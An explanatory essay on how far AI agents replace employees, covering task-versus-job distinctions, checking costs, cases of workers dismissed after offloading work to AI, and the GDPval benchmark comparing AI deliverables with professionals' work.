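# How far AI agents replace employees, and whether comparisons with typical workers are fair

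## What it means to say that an AI agent replaces an employee

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step assignments using tools such as files, a web browser or accounting software, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Companies use AI in customer support, recruitment, software development, finance and law, and some have announced job cuts that they attribute to AI. People who argue about whether agents are replacing employees often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI can do a task, that it can do a job, and that an employer has replaced somebody with it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept that AI can do many tasks while doubting that it can do many jobs.

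### Tasks, jobs and functions

A hypothetical accounts assistant at a wholesaler with forty staff has ordinary duties. In a normal month she enters supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders, reconciles the bank statement with the company's ledger, prepares payments, chases customers who are late, and takes calls from suppliers asking where their money is.

Each of these is a task, meaning one piece of work with a recognisable result. The reconciliation ends in a spreadsheet where every line of the bank statement has a matching ledger entry or an explanation. The deliverable is that spreadsheet in the form her manager receives it. Her job is all the tasks and responsibilities she holds, including some that never produce a file, such as noticing that a familiar supplier has changed its bank details. The finance department she works in is a function, as are support, sales and legal.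 A company can hand much of a function to software without eliminating any job in it.

The economics writer Tim Harford (2025) argues in *Whose job is safe from AI?* that most jobs are bundles of tasks "most efficiently done by the same person". For example, whoever entered the invoice is likely to know why it doesn't match the order. But these bundles can change. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on economic theory in which employers decide which tasks to combine by weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating more people. AI can shift that balance without fully automating any task, for instance by making it easier to pass the background of a disputed invoice to a colleague.

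Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Researchers often start from a list of each occupation's duties, such as the US Department of Labor's O\*NET, and judge whether AI could do or shorten each one. The accounts assistant would probably score high, since nearly everything she handles is text or numbers on a screen. Her score would not show that the wholesaler has bought an agent or that she is about to lose her job. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, warns against reading exposure measures on their own as predictions of job losses. Digital Watch reports in *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts* that most of these measures rest on static task descriptions and technical feasibility, and leave out whether automation would be profitable.

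If the assistant gives the bank statement to an AI tool and sends her manager the result as her own work, she is offloading. She keeps her job and salary, and her manager may not know that she used AI. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of a vacancy that the employer would otherwise have filled, because AI does the work. Unfilled vacancies matter as much as dismissals because a company can shrink its accounts team for years without firing anyone. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill before the US Senate, would likewise make companies report both layoffs that are "substantially due" to AI taking over people's functions and positions they chose not to refill for that reason. They would also have to report hiring and retraining that AI brought about, so that the government could estimate the net effect.

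### From a good document to an unneeded employee

Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager gives an agent last month's bank statement and ledger, and gets back a clean, correct reconciliation. At least five conditions stand between that spreadsheet and the end of the assistant's job:

1. The agent can do the task on the company's real records.
2. It does the task reliably.
3. It does so at an acceptable cost, once the company counts the time people spend checking.
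4. It covers enough of the job.
5. The employer reorganises the work, and cuts the post or leaves it unfilled.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) similarly treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as distinct stages. If any of these stages does not happen, the assistant keeps her job, at least for a while.

Even as evidence of capability alone, one good document shows less than it seems to, because somebody had to gather the inputs. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on office work, contrasts tasks that come with a tidy packet of sources with workspaces full of conflicting files that need reconciling. Much of the difficulty in reconciling real accounts comes from untidy records. For example, a customer may pay two invoices in one transfer, deduct something for damaged goods,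 and explain this in an email to the sales team. If an employee has to find that email for the agent, the agent has done only part of the task.

Reliability is harder because the agent works through a sequence of steps. It fetches the statement, matches the lines, investigates any unmatched items, posts corrections and drafts a summary. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 77% of the time. With ten such steps, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

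*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic theory on this arithmetic. It calls a step manual when a person does it without AI, augmented when AI does it and a person verifies the output, and automated when AI's output goes into the next step unchecked. Automated steps form a chain, and a person checks only the final output. In the model, that check costs the same however long the chain is, so the only downside of adding a step is a lower chance of success. A firm may therefore sensibly leave a step to AI even though a person would do it better, because handing it back would break the chain and add another check.

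The danger for the wholesaler is an error that the final check doesn't catch. If the agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, for example, the totals still agree. Some mistakes are severe errors, which cost far more than the task is worth. Sending one large payment to a fraudster could wipe out years of savings on data entry.

It is easy to underestimate how long checking an agent's work takes. Suppose the reconciliation takes the assistant three hours by hand, and the agent gets it right 80% of the time. She checks every result and redoes the failures by hand. If checking takes 40 minutes, her expected time is 40 + 0.2 × 180 = 76 minutes, so the agent saves her 104 minutes. If she can only check by tracing every line again, and that takes two hours, her expected time is 156 minutes and the agent saves her only 24. In general, with *h* for the time by hand, *c* for the time to check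 and *p* for the agent's success rate, the agent saves time only when *c* is less than *p* × *h*. This calculation favors the agent, because it assumes that her check catches every mistake.

Whether an agent replaces an employee also depends on cost. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a firm gives a task to AI only when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is below the person's. The AI's cost includes a fixed development cost spread over the number of uses, running costs, and an allowance for unreliability, rule breaches and reputational damage. The person's cost includes pay, human error, absence and turnover. The model describes what a cost-minimising firm would choose and does not forecast what firms will do, but it explains why the same agent can suit one employer and not another. The wholesaler would spread the set-up cost over twelve reconciliations a year, while an accounting firm with 400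 clients would spread it over 4,800.

Suppose all of that works, and the agent takes over the invoices, matching and reconciliation, which make up 60% of the assistant's week. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, object to counting this as the loss of 60% of her job, because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In their account, the effect on her job depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks. In a weak bundle, the AI can take some tasks while a person does the rest, so the job narrows. In a strong bundle, the tasks cannot be separated, and AI makes the person better at the job without replacing her. Chasing late payers looks separable, but deciding whether an odd invoice is a mistake or a fraud may not be, if the decision depends on having dealt with that supplier every week.

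The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes two possible outcomes when AI frees some of a worker's time. People may spend that time doing their remaining tasks better, or the job may shrink and need fewer people. He adds that the nature of the remaining work can change. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and dealing with clients. Fewer people qualify for that role, so wages can rise even as employment falls. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which a writer at the research group gives AI agents parts of his own work, makes the related point that once AI can do some tasks, people move to others and the bottleneck shifts.

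That protection has a limit. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a post disappears when the remaining human tasks are too small or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated role. Whether that happens depends partly on the size of the team. Four assistants who each lose 60% of their work have 1.6 jobs' worth left between them, so their employer could manage with two. A lone assistant who loses the same share still has two days' work a week, and her employer can cut the post only by finding somebody else to take the suppliers' calls.

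Management decides whether to make that last move, and may make it late or never. Demirer and colleagues distinguish the short run, in which a firm fits AI around existing jobs and wages, from the long run, in which it redesigns the jobs. The wholesaler could dismiss the assistant, wait until she leaves and not replace her, or move her to credit control. It could also use the saving to take on more customers. More generally, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how automation reduces the number of workers needed for the tasks it takes over, while higher productivity raises output and may raise the demand for labour again.

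The person who loses out may not be the one whose job AI has changed most. Gans shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a senior job can survive intact while the junior role that used to include the automated task disappears. At the wholesaler, the finance manager might spend an hour a week running the agent and keep a secure job, but no longer have an assistant.

Even after a job has disappeared, it can be hard to tell whether AI was the cause. California's SB 951, signed in September 2026, shows how a law's wording affects which layoffs count. An earlier version covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 951* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers those caused "in whole or in substantial part" and requires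 employers to list the job functions that the technology will take over. It applies to mass layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days, and to closures and relocations, at sites with at least 75 workers, so the wholesaler could let its assistant go without appearing in the figures.

Employers' own statements are weak evidence too. Since 2025, New York has asked companies to disclose whether their mass layoffs are related to AI. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no company cited AI in a notice in the year after the change, although announced job cuts attributed to AI rose across the country. The notices can't show whether AI played no part in New York's layoffs or employers preferred not to disclose it.

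### Four kinds of evidence

Reports of workers dismissed after handing their work to AI can show how a particular person lost a job, but not how often this happens or whether the AI could have done the rest of the job. Tests such as GDPval, in which professionals compare AI and human deliverables without knowing which is which, can show whether AI meets a standard on a defined assignment, but not whether it could handle the rest of the job. When a company uses AI with real customers or files, the results can reveal errors and checking work that a test misses, but the company has usually chosen where to try the AI and what to publish. Employment data can show whether jobs and vacancies fell across an occupation, but they do not easily separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy, and they miss changes within a job that do not appear in payroll records.

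Tests also overrepresent certain kinds of work. Epoch AI explains that researchers need to run tests quickly and often, so they pick clean tasks with a definite end. Evidence is thinnest on how much of a job AI covers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* notes that direct evidence on how AI is reshaping bundles of tasks within real projects remains limited.

### "As good as the average employee"

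Any comparison between AI and staff needs a human baseline, meaning the human performance used to judge the AI's result. "The average employee" can refer to several different baselines.

Saying that an AI agent replaces an employee can mean that its work matches the average quality of employees' work. For account reconciliations, that average would be the mean score across those produced by many human assistants. An AI can match that mean with a very different spread of errors. For example, if twenty human reconciliations each contain a $100 error, while nineteen of the AI's are perfect and the twentieth is wrong by $2,000, the average error is the same, but a finance manager would not regard the two as interchangeable.

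"Employee" can also mean the typical worker, whose performance is in the middle of the range among people paid to do the job. A worker can be typical overall while being slow at reconciling accounts and excellent on the phone, so an AI that reconciles accounts better than she does has outperformed her only at that task. The tester's choice of worker matters more when performance varies widely, and comparing the AI with an expert or a member of the public would set a different standard.

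If the wholesaler has a vacancy, the choice is between the agent and whoever applies at the wage on offer, and those applicants may be better or worse than the typical assistant. Sometimes nobody suitable applies, and the alternative is an outside bookkeeper one day a week or the owner doing the accounts. An agent well below the average assistant might still be an improvement on that. But a strong applicant may well already use AI, in which case the wholesaler is comparing an agent that works alone with a person who works with one.

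## Workers dismissed after handing their work to AI tools

Documented cases of workers dismissed after handing their work to AI are rarely evidence that the AI could have done their jobs. Most of the workers had broken a rule against using AI or had submitted work with serious mistakes. In the case that looks most like replacement, the worker had used AI openly, and accounts of why he lost his job conflict.

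### Contractors who broke a rule

OpenAI relies on contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, partly to stop it from flattering users. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some people had lost this work because they used AI to do it, based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two of the three said this had happened, and one called AI use "pretty much the one thing" that gets a contractor removed quickly. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires contractors for these projects, told Cox that its contracts forbid using large language models to do the work, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

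Nobody has published a count of these dismissals. One contractor said "tons" of people had been dismissed, out of thousands, and an internal document indicates that the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. It is also unclear how much of their work the dismissed contractors gave to AI tools. A contractor who asks ChatGPT to choose the better of two answers hands over more of the work than one who chooses and then asks ChatGPT to tidy up the explanation, but the rules for contractors who review others' work forbid even Grammarly, a writing assistant.

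A strict rule makes sense for this job because OpenAI is paying for human judgment. If ChatGPT rates its own answers, OpenAI gets something it could have produced itself for almost nothing. Cox also points to the risk of "model collapse", in which AI models get worse after training on text that other AI models wrote. The wholesaler's finance manager only needs the bank reconciliation to be right, whoever or whatever prepared it, but OpenAI's contractors are hired to provide work done by a human, so an AI rating breaks the contract even when it is accurate.

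According to Cox, the contractors' reviewers look for AI use by watching for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work that comes back very quickly. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Reviewers could miss someone who carefully rewrites the AI's text or wrongly flag a fast worker who often uses dashes, so some of the people removed may not have used AI at all. Because the reviewers aren't looking for inaccurate ratings, the dismissals also don't show whether the AI's ratings were worse than a person's would have been.

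People's own ratings can be very bad. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A contractor who secretly copied ChatGPT's opinions might well have done less damage.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Many of the people dismissed for errors are lawyers, probably because their mistakes end up in public court records. The best documented is Zachariah Crabill, who joined Baker Law Group in Colorado in early 2023 after a year as a prosecutor. One of the firm's clients had failed to respond in a civil case while representing themselves, and the court had entered a judgment of $31,350. Crabill had to write a motion to set the judgment aside, a kind he had never written before.

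The Colorado Supreme Court's *Stipulation to Discipline Pursuant to C.R.C.P. 242.19* (2023), a statement of facts agreed between Crabill and the state's attorney regulators, suggests that he handed over part of his legal research to ChatGPT. By his own account, he spent about six and a half hours adapting the firm's old motions, which already cited case law, and then asked ChatGPT for more cases to "bolster" the draft. He did not read those cases or check that they existed. Mollman (2023), in *A lawyer fired after citing ChatGPT-generated fake cases is sticking with AI*, repeats a local radio station's report that ChatGPT helped write the motion in minutes. That makes it sound as if Crabill handed over most of the job, but the stipulation is the better source.

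Crabill sent the draft to his paralegal and his acting supervisor on May 1, and the invented cases were still in it when he filed it on May 4. The next morning, while preparing for the hearing, he couldn't find the cases, but he did not withdraw the motion. When the judge asked about the citations, Crabill falsely blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit explaining that he had used ChatGPT.

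Baker Law Group fired Zachariah Crabill in July, Mollman reports. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023), the state's disciplinary judge suspended him in November for a year and a day. The judge stayed all but 90 days on the condition that he complete two years' probation.

His suspension is better explained by his failure to withdraw the motion and his false statement to the judge than by his use of ChatGPT. The stipulation classifies those two acts as knowing misconduct and his reliance on ChatGPT as negligence. Under the professional standards it applies, this sort of negligence generally leads to an admonition, while knowingly leaving false statements before a court can lead to suspension. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases* (2023) similarly concluded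 that the main problem seemed to be the cover-up. The firm made its own decision months before the suspension, and the invented cases, the lie and the embarrassment could each have contributed to that decision.

The case is also a poor basis for comparing AI with a lawyer. Crabill was new to this area of law and struggling with his workload, and his first supervisor had left soon after he arrived. After the hearing he filed a second motion with real citations and the correct legal standard, which suggests that the first had also used the wrong standard. It is unclear whether that mistake came from ChatGPT or from the old motions he had adapted. The court denied the second motion too, explaining that the client's facts did not justify setting the judgment aside, so even a flawless first motion might have lost.

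Crabill used a version of ChatGPT that is now more than three years old, but similar dismissals have continued. Cozen O'Connor fired an associate, Daniel Mann, after citations to non-existent cases appeared in its defence of an internet provider in Nevada. The firm attributed the dismissal to improper use of AI and pointed to its own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cozen O’Connor Fires Associate Over AI-Generated Fake Case Cites* (2025). A firm in Utah fired an unlicensed law clerk after a fake precedent got into a filing. He had told nobody that he was using ChatGPT. *Law clerk fired over ChatGPT use after firm’s filing used AI hallucinations* reports that the firm had no AI policy at the time and wrote one afterwards.

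Knowing about the danger doesn't always prevent mistakes. Danielle Malaty of the firm Goldberg Segalla had published an article on the ethics of AI in the legal profession. The legal news site Above the Law later reported that Malaty was "now out" after taking responsibility for a fake citation in a filing for the Chicago Housing Authority. The agency was contesting a $24 million verdict over lead paint poisoning. "Now out" could mean either that the firm dismissed Malaty or that Malaty resigned.

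Courts have penalised other lawyers for the same kind of error, but employers decide separately whether to dismiss them. ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations* reports that a judge fined Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan $3,000 and removed him from a lawsuit about a hoverboard that had allegedly exploded. In May 2026 Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, told a judge that he had drafted a motion with Anthropic's Claude because time was short. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that the motion contained "phantom" quotations. A firm may find it much easier to dismiss a clerk than a partner, so a list of dismissals probably over-represents junior staff as well as bad work.

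A lawyer's response to the mistake also matters. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated legal citations, but fined only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

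All these lawyers could have prevented their severe errors by checking. Looking up a case in a legal database takes little time, and Crabill discovered the problem within hours once he tried. But checking is becoming harder. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. When a brief misquotes a real case, somebody has to read the case to find the error, not just look it up.

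### A researcher who used AI openly

Kevin Cantera, a Mexican researcher in New Mexico, worked for an educational technology company that encouraged its staff to use AI. He used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to speed up his work, and he lost his job in 2025. *Mexican Researcher Dismissed After Using AI Tools at Work in the US*, an entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects Mexican press coverage of the case. According to the entry's overview, the company judged that AI could do his tasks, but the entry's summaries of articles in *Proceso* and *Zócalo* describe a general reduction in staff. AI wrote both the overview and the summaries, so they are weak evidence for either version.

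Some headlines made a different claim, that Cantera's employer fired him for using ChatGPT. According to the database entry, the company did not officially cite any breach of an AI policy. If the company decided that AI could do his tasks, it might have dismissed him even if he had never used ChatGPT. His use of AI could have drawn attention to how much of the work it could do, but this is speculation without a record of how the company reached its decision.

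Whether this counts as displacement depends on who or what does his research now. If the company cut staff in the same proportion whether or not AI could do their work, a general staff reduction is the better explanation. If it kept commissioning the same research and gave it to software, the case for replacement would be much stronger. Both explanations can be true, since a company that needs to save money may start by cutting the jobs it thinks AI can do.

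Cantera's case did not involve a worker handing work to AI, and neither did several court cases about workers whose employers replaced them with it. A court in Hangzhou ruled for a senior tech worker who had been replaced by AI (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*). Rome's labour court upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose role AI tools had made redundant (OECD, 2026, *Italian Court Rules AI-Driven Employee Dismissal Lawful*). In Australia, a worker won a claim against a company that had already decided to end the worker's employment (Information Age, 2026, *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI*). Judges in such cases decide whether the employer acted lawfully, not whether the AI does the job well.

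### Why dismissals over-represent bad work

When something goes wrong, an employer is much more likely to discover that a worker handed the work to an AI tool. Suppose 1,000 workers each do this, and 900 submit sound work while 100 submit bad work. Suppose also that employers catch and dismiss 1% of the first group and 30% of the second.

That makes 9 dismissals over sound work and 30 over bad work. Anyone who studied only these 39 dismissals would find that 77% involved bad work, although only 10% of all the work was bad. They would miss the 891 workers who submitted sound work and the 70 who submitted bad work but kept their jobs, because nobody would write news stories about them.

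More generally, if *b* is the share of offloaded work that is bad, and employers are *r* times as likely to catch bad work as sound work, then the share of dismissals that involve bad work is

*rb* / (*rb* + 1 − *b*).

In the example, *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 30, so 77% of the dismissals involve bad work. If employers were equally likely to catch sound and bad work, the same 77% would mean that 77% of all the work was bad. If they were 100 times as likely to catch bad work, only about 3% of all the work would be bad. Without knowing *r*, we can't calculate a failure rate from dismissals, however many we count.

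For lawyers, *r* is probably high. Opponents have good reason to check the cases cited in a brief, and a lawyer can't easily explain citing a case that doesn't exist. A correct AI-drafted paragraph contains no such error for them to find. Among OpenAI's contractors, reviewers look for signs of AI use rather than bad ratings, so *r* may be closer to one. Their dismissals might then be a fairer sample of offloaded work, but nobody has published how good that work was.

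An invented case is also easier to notice than a weak argument or the omission of an important precedent, either of which can look like ordinary poor lawyering. Stories about fake citations may therefore exaggerate how often AI fails and still leave out many of its failures.

Even a perfect count of AI's errors would be of little use for comparing AI with workers unless people's errors were counted too. Lawyers who don't use AI also misread cases and miss deadlines, and a firm that fires someone over a bad brief seldom explains publicly how it was written. Finding out whether AI made Crabill's motion worse would require comparing it with similar motions by similarly inexperienced lawyers who did not use AI.

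Anonymous surveys can reach workers whom no employer has caught, but their results depend heavily on the question. "Have you used AI at work without telling your manager?" would count someone who corrected the spelling in one email along with someone who let AI write a whole report. "Have you presented AI-generated work as your own?" comes closer to identifying people who handed their work to AI, but a yes wouldn't show whether the work was any good or whether the employer had a rule against it. Percentages also depend on who is surveyed, since the same number of people makes up a larger share of AI users than of all employees. Some respondents will be as reluctant to admit their AI use in a survey as to their manager.

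Workers have good reason to be reluctant to disclose that they use AI. If an accounts assistant at a wholesaler tells her manager that an AI tool now does her reconciliations in ten minutes, she might get praise and more interesting work, but the manager might also consider not replacing her when she leaves. If she keeps quiet, she can use the time she saves for other tasks or simply work less. Hidden use also complicates tests that compare AI with people, because AI may have done some of the work credited to people.

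### Whether good offloaded work is misconduct

Suppose the wholesaler has no rule about AI, and the assistant checks every line of the AI's reconciliation before sending her manager a correct spreadsheet under her own name. Has she done anything wrong?

In her defence, employers don't usually ask staff to declare the tools they use. The assistant doesn't report using a spreadsheet formula to add figures, and lawyers often copy from old motions. Crabill copied legal arguments from his firm's templates, but the disciplinary findings against him rest on the unverified ChatGPT citations and what he did about them. A federal judge who fined two New York lawyers over invented cases in 2023 wrote, in a passage Mollman quotes, that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The judge added that lawyers must still ensure that their filings are accurate. On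 this view, the assistant met her obligations because she took responsibility for the result and made sure it was right.

The employer can answer that it hired the employee to do the work personally, not just to deliver it. In New Zealand, the Employment Relations Authority affirmed in a Christchurch case that employees must personally perform their duties. The employment lawyer Jennifer Mills thinks this principle has implications for staff who use ChatGPT (De Boni, 2023, *ERA suggests getting ChatGPT to do your work may not work*). The employer can also object that a manager who believes a person did the work may check it for the wrong kinds of mistakes.

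The employer's argument seems strongest where the manager relies on a false belief about how the assistant did the work. Not mentioning a tool that nobody asked about is fairly innocent. But if the manager asks whether the assistant traced each payment by hand and she says yes, she has lied, even if the spreadsheet is accurate. The personal-performance argument is weaker when she checks everything, because it is hard to say why reviewing a formula's results counts as performing her duties but reviewing an AI's matches doesn't.

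Under Australian law, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), an employer has a stronger case for serious misconduct if it has trained its staff, directed them to use only approved AI systems and told them not to put confidential information into any others. Disciplinary action is harder to defend if there is no policy, or if the employee reasonably believed that the company allowed the tool, for example because a work laptop could open it without restriction. The Utah clerk was dismissed even though his employer had no such policy, but he had also let a fake precedent reach a court, so his dismissal doesn't show that an employer could safely fire someone for using AI to do good work.

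Two other rulings on AI and misconduct concern confidentiality and communication with colleagues rather than work handed to AI. Business Canterbury's *Employee breaches confidentiality by using GenAI* reports that New Zealand's Employment Relations Authority found that an employee had breached confidentiality by disclosing company information to a generative AI platform, and ordered the employee to maintain confidentiality in future. In Australia, the Fair Work Commission upheld Fujifilm Data Management Solutions' dismissal of a senior Java developer. It found that he had become "ungovernable", in part because he relied on AI to write messages to colleagues, not because he used it to write code. Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI* reports that the dispute began with his reply to a colleague's criticism.

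The New Zealand confidentiality case is relevant to the assistant, however. To have AI reconcile the accounts, she has to give it the bank statement and a list of what customers owe the company. If she does this through a personal account with an outside AI service, her employer may have a good case against her even if the reconciliation is correct.

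## Blind comparison of AI deliverables with professionals' work

OpenAI's test GDPval gives AI models and experienced professionals the same instructions and has other professionals judge the results blind. Dismissals are little evidence of the quality of AI's work, because they involve no such comparison. In GDPval's first results, from autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the professionals in just under half of comparisons. By April 2026, the best rate was about 85%. Both figures are for well-defined tasks that a person can do alone at a computer.

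### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) drew its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, finance, health care and government. In each sector, it selected the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, except that retail contributed only four, for a total of 44. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted each occupation's O\*NET duties into digital and non-digital, and an occupation qualified if digital duties made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

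OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the occupations GDPval covers, including software developers, lawyers, accountants and order clerks. The list also includes registered nurses, concierges and supervisors of police detectives, whose jobs involve a lot of work that doesn't produce a file. For example, GDPval can test how well a model writes a nurse's care plan, but it can't test the care a nurse gives patients.

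Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks, based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The human baseline is therefore expert work, which is probably better than a typical worker's.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a deliverable. The expert who wrote the task also produced the human deliverable. Other experts reviewed each task, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the material supplied. There are 1,320 tasks, but the published comparisons use a "gold" set of 220, five for each occupation. A professional needs an average of nearly seven hours to complete one of these 220 tasks.

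Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests AI models, reproduces one of the tasks. An audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram showing venues where to put the equipment. Two singers use earpieces but also want monitors (floor speakers) in front of them. The drummer sings too and wants a monitor at about ten o'clock. The bass player needs a microphone for banter, and connections for an accordion and an acoustic guitar. The plot has to show every amplifier, microphone and monitor in position, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. A technician on a real tour would have to learn most of these details from the band, but the test's brief supplies them, so the remaining work is to draw a clear diagram and get every detail right.

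The AI receives the same request and files as the professional and must produce the finished document. An expert in the occupation then reads the request, examines the unlabelled deliverables and ranks them. Each model attempts each task three times, and three experts grade each attempt, so one model's score rests on 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison takes more than an hour, which makes grading expensive. The blinding is also imperfect because a model's style can reveal its identity. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

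The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI's deliverable or calls a tie. If the AI wins 35 of 100 comparisons and ties 10, its rate is 45%.

Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI whose work is as good as the professionals' would have a win-or-tie rate somewhat above 50%. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons and so have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. In general, if a share *t* of comparisons are ties, equal quality gives a rate of (1 + *t*)/2.

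### From 48% to 85% in seven months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original test, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 38.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues first described the leading result as just over half of tasks, then corrected this to "just under half" in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives the newest rates from a laboratory. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, GPT-5.4 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is meant for harder work, scored 82.3%, less than GPT-5.5, so a gap of two or three points probably doesn't mean much.

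This is very fast progress, and the 2025 result is no longer the state of the art. Some of the rise may be specific to this kind of assignment, though. In 2025, OpenAI raised the GDPval score of an experimental version of GPT-5 by training it further for that purpose. The next model may be trained on tasks that resemble GDPval's more closely than an employer's own tasks do.

An AI deliverable can win with a mistake in it if the professional's is worse, and a usable one can lose, so GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% also doesn't measure how much of its work is correct.

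### Where the AI did well and badly

The average hides large differences between occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues found that in some occupations every model had a low win rate, while in others several models were close to parity with the professionals. The strongest models came closest to parity in the government, retail and wholesale sectors.

Those sector names can mislead. "Government" means recreation workers, compliance officers, social workers, administrative services managers and police supervisors, and the retail occupations include pharmacists and private detectives. A single task can also change an occupation's result a lot, because the 45 comparisons per occupation consist of nine judgments on each of five tasks. If a model went from losing every comparison on one task to winning every one, its win rate for that occupation would rise by 20 percentage points.

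The models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Claude did better than the other models on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did better on plain text.

The models often lost for mundane reasons. Gemini and Grok frequently left out promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors.

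Patwardhan and colleagues easily fixed some of these formatting problems with a general prompt that made GPT-5 convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. A company that dismissed GPT-5 after seeing its slides might therefore have been reacting more to the set-up than to the model's ability.

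Work that loses to an expert's can still be usable, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. Roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. A little under half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. In the other 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

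That last figure shows how much a single verdict depends on the judge. Across the gold set, pairs of human experts agreed only 71% of the time. The second look covered only GPT-5's losses, and a second look at its wins would presumably have overturned some of those too.

GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, and 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, so by a rough estimate 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2% that were catastrophic. A manager might be very happy with an assistant whose work is usable 82% of the time, but still be unable to keep them if one piece of work in fifty is catastrophic.

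### Scores that rank models against each other

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has published less about how its models compare with professionals on these tasks. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaces the win-or-tie rate with scores from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test. The table of professional work in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later model, includes neither measure.

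GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but compares one model's deliverable with another model's, not with a professional's work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The judge is also an AI model, drawn from a panel of three, so the results depend on how reliable AI graders are. Artificial Analysis converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600 as a reference point.

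On the usual Elo formula, a model with rating *A* can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

against a model with rating *B*, where a tie counts as half a win. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 1866, so it would score about 82% against the DeepSeek model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points, so the order of these three could easily be different.

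These ratings don't show whether a model beats a person, because the ranking and the gaps would stay the same if every model got worse by the same amount. Readers also can't safely compare ratings from different dates, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the scale's reference point in September.

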